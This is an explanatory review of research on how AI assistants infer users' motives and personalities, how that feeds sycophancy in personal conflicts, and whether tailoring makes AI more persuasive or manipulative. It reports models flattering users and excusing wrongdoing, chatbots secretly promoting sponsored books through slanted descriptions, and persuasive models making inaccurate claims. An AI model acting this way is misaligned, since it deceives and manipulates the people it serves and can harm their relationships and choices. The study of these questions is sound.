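*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter users' behaviour with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The algorithm picked tweets by predicting engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

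The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much users' average ratings normally vary:

| | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| **Anger expressed in the tweet** | +0.47 |
| **Hostility to the other political side** | +0.24 |
| **Anger felt by the reader** | +0.27 |
| **Happiness felt by the reader** | +0.12 |
| **Reader's opinion of the other political side** | −0.17 |
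| **Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets)** | +0.06 |
| **Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets)** | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour suggested they preferred it. But when asked, users said they liked its choices only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less. The average for political tweets fell only a little, from 0.52 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", so users still wanted most of what the algorithm chose.

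Users who said they didn't want angry tweets were probably sincere, rather than embarrassed to admit that they enjoyed them. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and made a new list of the ten that the user most wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and people trying to look fair-minded would presumably have rejected those too. However, a website that followed users' answers might show them even less of what their opponents think.

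The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the researchers looked at only the top of each feed. The results are averages, so an assistant can't use them to determine whether a particular person who keeps scrolling wants to stop. But they show that a company can increase the time people spend on its platform while giving them political content they want less.

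### What conversations reveal about personality

A chat assistant has more evidence about its users than a record of clicks would provide, because they write to it in sentences, often about their work, health and families. Researchers have tested how well models can infer personality from such text, mostly using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

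*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports an early test in which 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in a personality questionnaire. GPT-4 estimated their traits from the transcripts. When the chatbot was told to draw out people's personalities without telling them, the estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.44 on average. The correlation was 0.22 when the chatbot was only getting to know them and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A correlation of 0.12 explains little more than 1% of the differences between people. Participants found the secret assessment about as pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat, which is worrying if somebody wants to use the results to persuade them.

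Longer accounts of people's lives didn't make the estimates much better. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), three models read interviews in which American adults described recent emotional and social experiences. The models' trait scores never correlated above 0.27 with the interviewees' own answers, and the models rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious. Yet GPT-4o mini gave almost the same scores each time it was run on the same interviews, three times in all, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have thought it was working well.

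Training on real chats may help a model infer users' personalities. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model often beat chance. For extraversion, its accuracy was 44% above the baseline on chats about relationships and personal reflection. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy never exceeded 61%, though it improved with longer histories.

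All three experiments checked the models against questionnaires in which people described themselves. A model with a perfect score could predict what users say about themselves, so these results can't justify believing the model over the user. The results are also weak evidence about motives, because an agreeable person might ask about a friend's wedding out of guilt, curiosity or a wish to make up.

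When a model lacks evidence about someone, it may rely on a stereotype. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, gave an open model the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages that stated who they were. The model was often right about country and gender, but it misidentified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Its explanations showed that it associated technical subjects with men and contemporary interests with young people. A longer history wouldn't necessarily correct this, since most of the information it used about gender and country was in the first 5% of a person's messages. These were guesses about demographics, but a model could also use stereotypes to guess a user's motives.

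### What assistants store about users

Some assistants write down their conclusions about users. ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and uses them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from people who had donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without being explicitly asked. About half described something psychological, and 73% of those recorded a desire, meaning a preference, wish or goal. One note in the paper recorded a user's fear of failure in big career decisions.

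Most notes stayed close to what users had said. GPT-4o judged that 77% were stated in or paraphrased from the user's messages and another 14% were logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, though some of those may have come from uploaded files it didn't have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The user may well like Nirvana, but might also have been choosing music for someone else.

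Even an accurate note can mislead later. If our user complains about social media after one bad night, "User wants to spend less time on social media" is a fair summary of the message. But it leaves out how strongly they meant it, and six months later it may be out of date.

Models often mistake a single request for a lasting trait. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list facts about users from their conversations and asked human annotators whether the evidence supported each one. Of the items that annotators were unsure about, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French" after one translation request. Another 16% treated details of the task as facts about the user. For example, one user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded the invented applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own.

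Many of these errors are easy to fix. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to flag unsupported items and had the first model revise them, which raised the share of items that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. But the annotators were strangers reading the chats, so they could judge only whether a claim followed from the text. Users would be better judges of whether the claim was true, if assistants let them see and correct it.

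### When behaviour should count for more

An assistant should give behaviour more weight than words when predicting what someone will do. If a user has missed their last four deadlines and says they will finish a report tonight, an assistant helping them write to the client should suggest promising it for later in the week, even though the user may be completely sincere. The assistant should also trust records over what users say on matters of fact, such as when someone says they hardly use an app but their phone shows three hours a day.

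Behaviour deserves more weight as evidence of what someone wants when they chose calmly, knew the alternatives and could easily have taken them. Suppose a user sets a time limit on an app built to hold their attention, removes it one Sunday morning and doesn't replace it for three months. That is much better evidence that they changed their mind than scrolling past midnight would be. The assistant should still ask, because the user may just have forgotten to turn the limit back on.

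Otherwise the assistant should take the goal from what the user says, and the user's latest statement should replace an old note in memory. Wrongly doubting a user who wants to cut down does more harm than wrongly believing one who doesn't, because the first withholds help from someone who is struggling and has asked for it, while the second produces a plan the user will ignore.

The assistant can then use the fact that the user spends three hours a night online to make a better plan. Good intentions at bedtime haven't worked, so it might suggest charging the phone in the kitchen for a week, which could help whether the cause is weak will or habit. If the user says no because those evenings online are the best part of their day, the assistant should drop the plan.

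## What happens when an assistant guesses at motives in a personal conflict?

An assistant that assumes a user only wants to hear that they are right tends to agree with them. People who get such answers become less willing to make up with the other person. Guessing at the other person's motives can also make a quarrel worse, because the assistant has heard only one side and people accuse others more readily when a machine's output supports the accusation.

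Suppose a user writes, "My sister told our parents I'd lost my job before I was ready to tell them. I haven't answered her calls for two weeks. Am I in the wrong?" The assistant has to guess what the user wants, and it may also guess why the sister told their parents. She could have been worried about the user's rent, wanted to look like the responsible child, or mentioned it by accident.

### How a low opinion of the user becomes flattery

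Assistants reassure people much more than other people do. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced a benchmark called ELEPHANT, which measures how far a reply protects the user's "face". This is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people try to keep up in front of others. The researchers compared eight models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers that people had written:

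| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassures the user without criticism** | 76% | 22% |
| **Hedges instead of advising directly** | 87% | 20% |
| **Suggests only ways of coping** | 53% | 17% |
| **Accepts the user's assumptions** | 90% | 60% |

The human answers came from Reddit and from advice columnists, who can be blunt, so they weren't necessarily better. But ELEPHANT also includes 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which other users judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models judged the poster not to be at fault in 42% of these cases. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

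The later study by Cheng and colleagues suggests a reason. The researchers asked models for three likely accounts of the user and had them score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as whether the user was right, wanted validation or wanted information. They call the answers "verbalized assumptions". On three collections of personal questions, the phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 12% to 16% of the models' accounts. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it appeared in more than a quarter of the accounts of forum users who were in the wrong. On a sample of ordinary chats, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

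The assumption is often unflattering. One forum user had been ignoring supermarket parking spaces reserved for groups such as veterans and expectant mothers. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.3 to the explanation that this person "knows they may be in the wrong but seeks validation or reassurance". An assistant that assumes the same about the user with the sister may well call two weeks of silence understandable because it assumes the user came to hear that.

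To test whether such assumptions affect replies, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering them towards assuming, for example, that the user was right or wanted validation or emotional support made replies more reassuring and less direct. Steering them towards assuming that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less reassuring and slightly less likely to accept the user's framing.

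An assistant can flatter a user whether its opinion of them is high or low. It may approve of the two weeks of silence because it thinks the user is right, or because it thinks the user can't bear to be wrong. In the first case it needs to judge the quarrel better, and in the second it needs to be more willing to disappoint people.

The steering experiments don't fully prove that assumptions cause flattery. A direction that represents "this person wants comfort" may also carry a comforting tone, so adding it could change the tone directly. Some evidence suggests that steering by assumptions differs from steering by flattery itself. Steering with probes trained on flattery lowered a score for the general quality of the replies by half or more in some cases, while steering by assumptions lowered it by about 10% at most.

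Steering a model towards the assumption that the user wanted an objective view made its replies hedge more, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that puts less weight on objectivity is more opinionated, and so more direct. An assistant that tries to be objective about the sister might list considerations on both sides and never say whether two weeks is too long.

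Steering also had little effect on whether models went along with wrong answers to trivia questions or false beliefs about cancer. Correcting these errors requires relevant knowledge, which a model doesn't gain from a better opinion of the user.

A low opinion of users does not always lead to flattery. The copy of Qwen trained on stories of exploitative users flattered people least, perhaps because its training also taught it to resist what such users want.

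### When the user does want reassurance

A developer could argue that many people who describe a quarrel to an assistant want reassurance. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 48 statements worded to invite reassurance, such as "Does my resume look okay? I'm embarrassed by it." Participants chose between information, esteem support (such as validation) and emotional support (such as empathy). Some chose the kind they thought the speaker was mainly seeking from another person, while others imagined asking an AI and chose the kind they would expect.

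Participants chose esteem or emotional support 94% of the time when the question was addressed to a person, but 58% when it was addressed to an AI. For 50 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%. Cheng and colleagues argue that models learn from conversations between people and so overestimate how often their users want comfort.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because one group judged what a stranger was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect. The researchers also ran a test with more similar wording, asking people what the writer of either a "message" or a "user message to an AI" wanted. People again thought the AI user wanted more information and practical help.

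But the figures also support the developer's reply, since people still chose esteem or emotional support in more than half of their answers about AI. A model that guesses a user wants reassurance will often be right, though some ChatGPT users complain about reassurance they never asked for.

An assistant can comfort someone without telling them they were right. It can say that losing the chance to break the news must have hurt, and also that two weeks of silence is a harsh response to something the sister may have done out of worry.

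Models can also be slow to drop the assumption that a user wants validation. Cheng and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user openly sought validation, then switched halfway through to asking for an objective view and repeated that aim in every later message. At the end, the models still scored this user 0.39 higher for validation-seeking than a user who had wanted objectivity from the start. When the user switched the other way, the leftover effect was only 0.20. An assistant should believe a user who says "I want to know if I'm being unfair to her", though a little carry-over is reasonable because someone who wanted validation a few minutes ago may still want some.

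The assumption may do more damage in very long conversations. The researchers had three models assess eight transcripts, each with more than 500 exchanges, from six people who suffered severe psychological harm as chatbots drew them into delusions. All three models gave higher scores to assumptions linked to flattery (especially that the person wanted emotional support, company or a sense of belonging) than to assumptions such as that the person wanted information. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores linked to flattery rose as the conversations went on. For Llama-70B, both kinds of score fell, perhaps because it handles long texts badly.

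Eight transcripts can't show that such assumptions caused the harm. The models' assumptions may have been correct, and these people may have been looking for company more and more. Even then, giving them the agreement they wanted would have been a bad way to help.

### Siding with whoever asks

The sister can't correct the user's account, and she might tell the story differently. A later version of ELEPHANT tests how much this matters by giving models the same conflict from each person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that the models told both people they weren't in the wrong in 48% of cases.

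It may sometimes be reasonable for the assistant to tell both people they did nothing wrong, because each person's account can stress different facts. But a user who hears "you did nothing wrong" learns very little if the assistant would have told the sister the same thing.

Models that reason before answering may do better. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1 sided with both people less often. How people reach the model may also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found different amounts of flattery in replies from chat interfaces and replies from the APIs that programmers use. A developer who tests only the API could therefore misjudge what app users see.

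### What flattery does to a quarrel

Flattery makes people more certain that they are right and less willing to make amends. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

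In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom the forum r/AmITheAsshole had blamed in a conflict. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI set up either to endorse their actions or not to.

Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed the average ratings, compared with the critical ones:

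| | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone** | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| **Imagined conflict, varying its stated author** | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| **Own conflict, live chat** | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

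These results did not change significantly when the reply had a warm, human-like tone or when people were told that a human had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the result. An assistant that talks only about the user's right to break their own news gives the user no new reason to wonder why the sister told their parents.

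People rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same AI again. Developers train models partly on what users prefer, so this preference can make models more flattering even if nobody intends it. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues contrast this unintended flattery with human flattery, which is deliberate and self-interested.

Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have thought they were getting an independent opinion. Those who saw their adviser as more objective were also swayed more. This is a further problem for a developer who wants to give people the reassurance they ask for.

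The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much came from criticism making them sorry. The researchers also measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, not whether they made up with anyone.

It's also unclear whether everyone in the live chats should have apologised. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in a preprint, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and the critical AI hadn't heard the other side either. An assistant that talked wronged people into apologising would score well on willingness to repair, so developers shouldn't simply train assistants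 to maximise it.

### When an assistant suspects the other person

When an assistant takes a user's side, it often suggests something bad about the other person, such as that the user's sister wanted to embarrass them. People are usually reluctant to make accusations, but an assistant's opinion can make them more willing to.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, collected true and false statements about people's plans for the weekend. They trained an algorithm that could tell them apart 67% of the time. Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies. The author of a statement was sure of a bonus only if the judge didn't accuse them of lying.

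Only 19% of judges made an accusation without the algorithm, compared with 30% when everyone saw its verdict. Of the judges who saw the verdict "lie", only 40% accused the author, so they didn't follow the algorithm blindly.

Another group could choose to pay five pence for the verdict, and about a third did. When the algorithm's verdict was that the statement was a lie, 85% of these people made the accusation, and this wasn't simply because they were keener to accuse. In a further group, the researchers withheld the verdict from everyone who asked for it, and those judges accused 28% of the time, not significantly more than the 21% among those who hadn't asked.

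A user who asks an assistant "Is my sister lying about why she told them?" is more like the people who paid for a verdict than those who were given one without asking. But accusing a stranger of making up their weekend plans has few consequences, and most people would think harder before accusing a sister. An assistant would also usually hedge, while the algorithm's only outputs were "true" and "false".

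The algorithm did better than the unaided judges, but it still misclassified 47% of true statements as lies, so most of the statements it flagged would be true wherever lies are rare. An assistant's guess about a motive could easily be worse, because nobody can train the assistant on a large set of quarrels in which the real motives are known.

An unfounded suspicion can also provoke behaviour that seems to confirm it. Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and that this helps explain why they escalate the conflict. People prompted to see an opponent as biased behaved more confrontationally, which made them look biased in turn. Kennedy and Pronin call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral". The supposed sources of bias can include self-interest and personal feelings, according to Psychology in Action's *Biased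 About Biases*, so an assistant could start such a spiral by telling a user that a sister is "probably just jealous". If the user then accuses the sister of jealousy, she may reply angrily, and the user may take her anger as proof.

### What opponents miss about each other

People on opposite sides of a conflict often explain the same behaviour by different motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties engages in conflict with the other. Participants rated motives from 1 to 7:

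| | Love of its own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant's own party** | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| **Opposing party** | 3.53 | 4.56 |

Waytz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why each side supported attacks on the other. On a scale from 1 to 4, Israelis rated Palestinians' hatred at 3.27, and Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost the same, at 3.29. But Israelis rated Palestinians' love of their own people at 2.23, while Palestinians rated it at 3.34.

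The Israelis in this study were right to see hatred, at least if we accept what Palestinians said about themselves, but they mostly missed the love that went with it. An assistant that guesses cynically about a family conflict can make the same mistake. The sister may have enjoyed looking responsible and also been frightened for the user. If the assistant mentions only the first motive, it misleads the user even if that motive is real.

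Palestinians saw more hatred in Israelis than Israelis saw in themselves. This gap alone doesn't show which group was mistaken, because people may flatter their own side.

In another sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred than to love were less willing to negotiate and more likely to think that Palestinians can't change. The correlations were weak (−0.23 and 0.27), and pessimism about peace could also lead people to assume hatred.

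The tendency can be easy to reverse, though. Waytz and colleagues recruited a new group of 331 Democrats and Republicans and offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. Those without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those with it rated them at 4.35 and 4.70. The people offered money were also a little more optimistic about reaching agreement, but not significantly more willing to negotiate. Some may just have guessed what the other party would say about itself, but making that guess is useful in a quarrel too.

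An assistant could prompt a similar effort by asking, "If your sister were here, what would she say about why she told them?" Nobody in these studies tried this with families, and family conflicts may differ from conflicts between political parties. But the question takes little effort to ask and doesn't require the assistant to pick a motive.

Models may need little prompting to interpret an absent person's motives charitably, since they judged the whistleblowing physician's motives more kindly than people did. But that study included no user whose side the models might favor, so we don't know how they would describe the physician to the colleague he had reported.

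### Doubting a motive that someone has explained

An assistant can also be too reluctant to accept a motive. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*, a user complains that the model kept correcting points the user had already addressed. Even when told that someone had explained their own motive, the model might answer that there could be other reasons. The user objects that this replaces direct evidence with "generic uncertainty".

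This is one person's complaint, without a transcript, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But the objection is a good one, because there could always be other reasons, and pointing that out tells the user nothing. If the sister has said, "I told them because I was scared you'd lose the flat," she might be making excuses, but her explanation is still better evidence than the assistant's guess, unless something the user has mentioned contradicts it.

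The assistant should also consider whether the user's report supports their own side of the conflict. If a user who is angry with their sister passes on a kind explanation of what she did, the report is more credible because it weakens the user's own case. If the user says the sister admitted acting out of spite, the assistant has more reason to be careful, because people who are hurt can misremember or exaggerate. It could ask what the sister actually said.

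If the sister hasn't explained herself at all, the assistant can tell the user that it doesn't know why she did it. It can still answer the question by saying that the news was the user's to tell and they have every right to be annoyed, but that two weeks is a long time to leave her calls unanswered without hearing her reasons. It can suggest that the user could pick up the next time she rings and ask her.

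## Does a model of a user's motives make an assistant more persuasive or more manipulative?

A model of a user's motives probably makes an assistant only slightly more persuasive. In the largest trial so far, arguments tailored to the user moved opinions less than half a point further on a 100-point scale than untailored ones did. But such a model can make an assistant much more manipulative if the developer has trained the assistant to win approval or keep people talking, because the assistant can then learn which users a trick will work on.

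### A test for manipulation

An assistant's influence is persuasion if the user would still see a good reason to follow its advice after it explained exactly how it was trying to influence them, including anything it had left out. Otherwise, it is manipulation.

Suppose a user asks whether to pay $900 for a course in public speaking. She says she wants to give better presentations. The assistant guesses, correctly, that she also wants her colleagues to look up to her. It could appeal to that wish in two ways:

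- "If you'd also like more recognition at work, you could offer to present your team's results. That costs nothing, and more people will notice it than a certificate."
- "The people who get ahead at your company don't hesitate over something like this."

To explain the first reply, the assistant would say it mentioned recognition because it guessed she cared about it. She might be embarrassed, but the suggestion would be just as good. To explain the second, it would have to admit it knows nothing about who gets ahead at her company and wrote the sentence because people who fear falling behind are easier to sell to. The sentence would then give her no reason to buy the course. Both replies rely on the same correct guess, so an appeal to status is not manipulative in itself.

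The test is whether the reason still holds after the user learns how the assistant tried to persuade them, which is different from whether they are still persuaded. People may go on wanting something after they learn that an advert made them want it, and they may reject good advice because they dislike being studied.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers told a chatbot to steer people towards sponsored books, 61.2% picked one. When they also warned people about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5% still did, and the drop was not statistically significant.

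The chatbot's influence was still not honest. People could see from the label which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how it was promoting them. Its descriptions of sponsored books were more than 60 words longer on average, and it often added caveats when describing the others. Conversations in which it did more of this were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. Someone who knew that a book's description was lukewarm only because the book wasn't sponsored would have good reason to reconsider the book.

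The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and asked again whether they wanted to keep their book or take $1 instead. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had wanted to keep it at first, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. The chatbot may still have manipulated the rest into choosing their book, even if they really wanted it by then.

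### Do tailored messages work better?

Most trials of tailored persuasion have given models people's age, politics or personality. None of the trials below gave a model a list of someone's hidden motives, so they are indirect evidence about cynical user models, but they do show how much more persuasive an assistant can be when it knows about the person it is talking to.

Early results suggested that matching a message to its reader can make it more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had versions of ChatGPT write adverts and political appeals for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven studies with 1,788 people, they tested 33 effects of this matching, and 20 were statistically significant.

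In the last study, ChatGPT wrote adverts for 297 people whose personalities the researchers had already measured. People who first saw a personalized advert for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a general one. The difference for Nike sneakers was not significant. Adverts for Rome may be easier to tailor, since they can describe its nightlife to one person and its history to another.

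Telling people about the tailoring made no significant difference in a study of 471 people. That is unsurprising by the test above, because an extravert who learns why an advert mentioned nightlife still has a reason to visit Rome.

Many of these studies asked people to compare an advert written for people like them with one written for their opposites. People may prefer the matched advert only because the other one puts them off, even if the matched advert is no better than an ordinary one. The effects were weaker when researchers asked what people would pay instead of how persuasive they found the message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. It found that people rated real Facebook political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality.

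In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested how 200-word arguments written by GPT-4 affected opinions on four political issues among 8,587 Americans. One group read a general argument, a second read one tailored to between one and nine facts about each reader, such as age, religion and party, and a third read one tailored to false facts. A control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, the general argument moved opinions by 6.20 points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12.

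The difference between the general and the correctly tailored argument was not statistically significant, and using more facts about the reader didn't help. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that GPT-4 relied on stereotypes. An argument written for a typical young Democrat may have missed what the actual reader cared about. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that the result doesn't show that personalization can't work.

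The wrongly tailored argument did significantly worse than the general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals tailored to the wrong person also consistently did worse than general ones. Correctly tailored appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another.

An assistant that guesses at a user's motives therefore risks more than it stands to gain. It would have to guess correctly about 88% of the time to break even if a correct guess adds 0.43 points (the average benefit in the large trial described next) and a wrong guess subtracts 3.08 (the difference between the general and the wrongly tailored argument). This figure is rough because it combines two trials and the false facts were completely wrong. But models' inferences about personality are so weak that even a much lower threshold would be hard to reach.

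### Do tailored conversations work better?

A model in a conversation can respond to what someone says, so it might make better use of personal information. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of cases where the two weren't equally persuasive.

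The trial became a well-known example of AI microtargeting, partly because the article also said that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. That claim came from a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error ranges from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The trial still shows that GPT-4 with personal information beat human debaters, but not that the information was the reason.

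A much larger trial could detect smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. The models tried to change people's minds, and the researchers compared several ways of making them better at it:

| | Extra change in opinion, in points out of 100 |
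|---|---|
| **Personalizing the arguments** | +0.43 |
| **Using ten times as much computing power in training** | +1.59 |
| **Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence** | +2.29 |
| **Choosing the reply that another model predicts will persuade most (open models)** | +2.32 |
| **Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one** | +3.50 |

Without personalization, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points, and personalization made it about 5% more effective. None of the three personalization methods tested, including giving the model the user's own explanation of their view, added more than one point.

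The number of factual claims mattered more than personalization. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, so personalization had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A model can therefore manipulate people without knowing anything about them. If it said, "I gave you 25 claims because a long list is convincing, and about ten of them are wrong," most people would want to reconsider the issue. The false claims don't seem to be why this method works, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it was no more persuasive.

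The results on tailoring conflict less than they seem to. Matz and colleagues mostly studied products, where tastes differ, while people of all kinds may find the same facts about a sanctions policy convincing. A small trial is also likely to either miss an effect of 0.43 points or exaggerate it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a review of 57 studies in which tailored health leaflets were better at changing behaviour. A leaflet for a pregnant smoker can cover the risks to her baby, so tailoring may work best where people need different information.

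### Persuasion trials from 2026

More recent trials have also found that personal information adds little to the persuasiveness of everyday advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario unfamiliar to all 407 participants. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did not use the user's context.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, a second had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. People felt closer to all three as the days passed, but no closer to the two personalized versions than to the third. In a separate task at the end, people who had used the personalized versions accepted no more of the AI's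 impossible suggestions than the others did.

After the first day, people were less willing to take advice from either personalized version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an adviser who already seems to know you can feel intrusive. But the version with a memory had no stored information to use that day, so the cause may instead be the different instructions given to the models. These assistants weren't being used to persuade anyone, so the trial is better evidence about ordinary use than about what deliberate persuasion could achieve.

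Physiological signals may help a persuader more than a profile does. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not.

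After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. This suggests influence that fails the test, but the changes in people's opinions don't clearly fit that reading. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without it, with no clear evidence that this difference shrank after the disclosure. Knowing about the sensing may have changed what people thought of the chatbot more than it reduced the chatbot's influence on them.

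This study was very small. The disclosure always came halfway through, so people may just have been getting tired of the chatbot. The version without signals also lacked the instruction to infer the user's state, so some of the benefit may have come from that instruction or from the more assertive style that went with it. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals.

The closest test of a cynical user model used simulated people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in old London court cases. Some trained only against simulated courts that weighed the evidence correctly. Others also faced courts with biases, including motivated reasoning, a preference for staying close to what one already believes. For example, a court that puts the chance of guilt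 at 30% and should move to 80% after hearing the evidence might stop at 60%.

The prosecutors trained against a variety of courts changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more. This suggests that preparing for people who resist evidence helps a persuader, but language models played all the courts, and real people may resist in other ways.

### What facts can do

Evidence can weaken a belief even when people may have a motive for holding it. Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by people's needs, such as the need to feel special or in control, which on a cynical view suggests that facts shouldn't work very well on believers. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether they could. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 then argued against that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%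 on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

These conversations were highly personal, but GPT-4 responded to the reasons people gave and didn't need to guess at hidden ones. Some participants may well have believed the theory because it made them feel special. If so, many of them still changed their minds when they saw better evidence.

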